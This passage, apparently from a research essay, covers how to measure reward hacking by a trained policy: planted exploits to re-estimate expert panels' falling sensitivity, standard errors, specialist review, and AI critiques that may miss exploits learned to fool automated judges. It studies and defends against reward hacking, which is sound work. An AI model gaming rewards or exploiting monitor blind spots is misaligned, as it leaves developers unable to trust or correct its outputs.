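Suppose that by the next round exploitation has risen to 30% and sensitivity has fallen to 30%. The panel flags 9 of the 30 exploitative outputs and 3.5 of the 70 sound ones, so the flagged share drops to 12.5%. A developer who looked only at flags would conclude the policy had improved. Correcting with the old sensitivity gives $0.075/0.45$, or 16.7%, which is also a fall. Only the new sensitivity gives the true rate, $0.075/0.25$, or 30%.

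| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| True exploitation | 20% | 30% |
| Panel sensitivity | 50% | 30% |
| Flagged outputs | 14% | 12.5% |
| Estimate with the first round's sensitivity | 20% | 16.7% |
| Estimate with a new sensitivity each round | 20% | 30% |

As with the correction for an automated judge, evaluators have to measure the panel's sensitivity again in every round, with plants that keep up with the policy. Even then the estimate is noisy. If $n$ is the number of real outputs, $m$ the number of plants and $k$ the number of controls, its standard error is approximately

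$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \pi^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{k}}$$

With 300 real outputs, 50 plants and 100 controls, the standard error of the corrected rate is 6.7 points in the first round and 12.5 in the second. Detecting the rise from 20% to 30% reliably would take about 16 times as many outputs, plants and controls. The fall in sensitivity from 50% to 30% is easier to detect, and 50 plants in each round are just enough to distinguish it from chance. A developer who sees such a fall should treat steady or falling flags as uninformative, even if the corrected rate is too uncertain to report.

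Specificity matters most when exploits are rare. If only 1% of outputs are exploitative, nearly all the flags at 95% specificity will be false alarms, and an unlucky sample can give a negative estimate. Having a specialist review the flags, as proposed earlier, reduces this problem. If the specialist dismisses all the false alarms and no real exploits, the first-round panel's rate of confirmed flags is 10%, and dividing by the sensitivity of 50% again gives 20%. The standard error falls from 6.7 points to about 4.5, but this requires about 42 reviews. Evaluators should send the flagged plants through the same review to check that the specialist doesn't dismiss real exploits.

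### Helping graders notice more

The most direct remedy for low sensitivity is to give experts more time. This would probably have helped the QuALITY evaluators, who used their full three minutes, but more time doesn't guarantee higher sensitivity. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* summarizes a BMJ training trial in which reviews took nearly two hours on average, with or without training. A physician needs a specific task for the extra time, such as checking doses against a formulary.

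Training reviewers has done little so far. The same review pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the results varied widely. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concludes from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection, and that emailed reminders to use a checklist probably make little or no difference. More structured help may work better. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior reviewers with an online tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual process did. But a panel that relies on a checklist may miss gaps in the rubric, as graders who use the training rubric do.

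The case for subspecialists is stronger. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomized trial in which adding a statistical reviewer to the clinical ones improved the manuscripts. The trial measured manuscript quality, not the number of errors found, but it still supports having a nephrologist read the kidney cases.

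Reference material helps less consistently. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave automated judges the official solution, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 0.3 points and that of the weaker Qwen3-235B rose by 3.1. *RefGrader* (2025) reports substantially better grading when a judge works through several reference solutions in steps, so how a grader uses the material matters. A grader may also treat every departure from the reference as a mistake. For a clinical panel, a drug reference or a current guideline is safer than a model answer, because graders can miss whatever the model answer omits.

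Requiring graders to check sources helps them catch false citations. Gilbert explains in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the rules of First Proof's second round required correct citations. A grader can expose an invented reference in a minute, but may need half an hour of reading to find that a real one doesn't support the claim. Evaluators can ask physicians to open one randomly chosen source per answer and copy the sentence that supports the claim. If 10% of citations are unsupported, 50 such checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Nobody seems to have tested how much requiring these checks improves expert grading.

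#### AI-written critiques

A language model can also read the answer before the expert does and list possible faults. Dekoninck and colleagues did this with o4-mini, which summarized each proof and pointed out likely gaps but gave no verdict. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two mathematically trained experts examined 29 proofs that an AI check had marked as wrong, and confirmed errors in 26. The other three were correct, but the AI had compared them with a more extensive published proof and marked them wrong for omitting a case they did not need.

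Graders who see a critique may check only the problems it raises. Suppose physicians working alone catch half of all exploits, while the critic catches 80% of ordinary errors but only 10% of those that the policy has learned to hide from automated judges. Physicians who rely on the critic would find more errors overall early in training but far fewer of the learned exploits later. They would then miss the same kinds of errors as the training judge, even though their grades were never part of the reward.

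Dekoninck and colleagues looked for such a bias by comparing how often the human judges agreed with o4-mini before and after they started receiving the summaries, and found no significant difference. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because overall agreement can stay the same if the summaries correct some verdicts and make others wrong. The researchers were more cautious where bias mattered most, leaving out the summaries when o4-mini had also selected the proofs. Another reason for caution is that most of the models they tested judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. For example, o3 was 76.9% accurate on its own proofs and between 84.8% and 87.8% accurate on the rest.

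The critic should therefore belong to a different model family from both the policy and the training judge. Physicians should grade each answer before and after they see the critique, and the evaluators should keep both grades. On planted exploits and controls, comparing the two grades shows how many flaws the critique helped physicians find and how many sound answers it led them to mark as flawed. On real outputs, only the first grade can serve as a check independent of automated judges.
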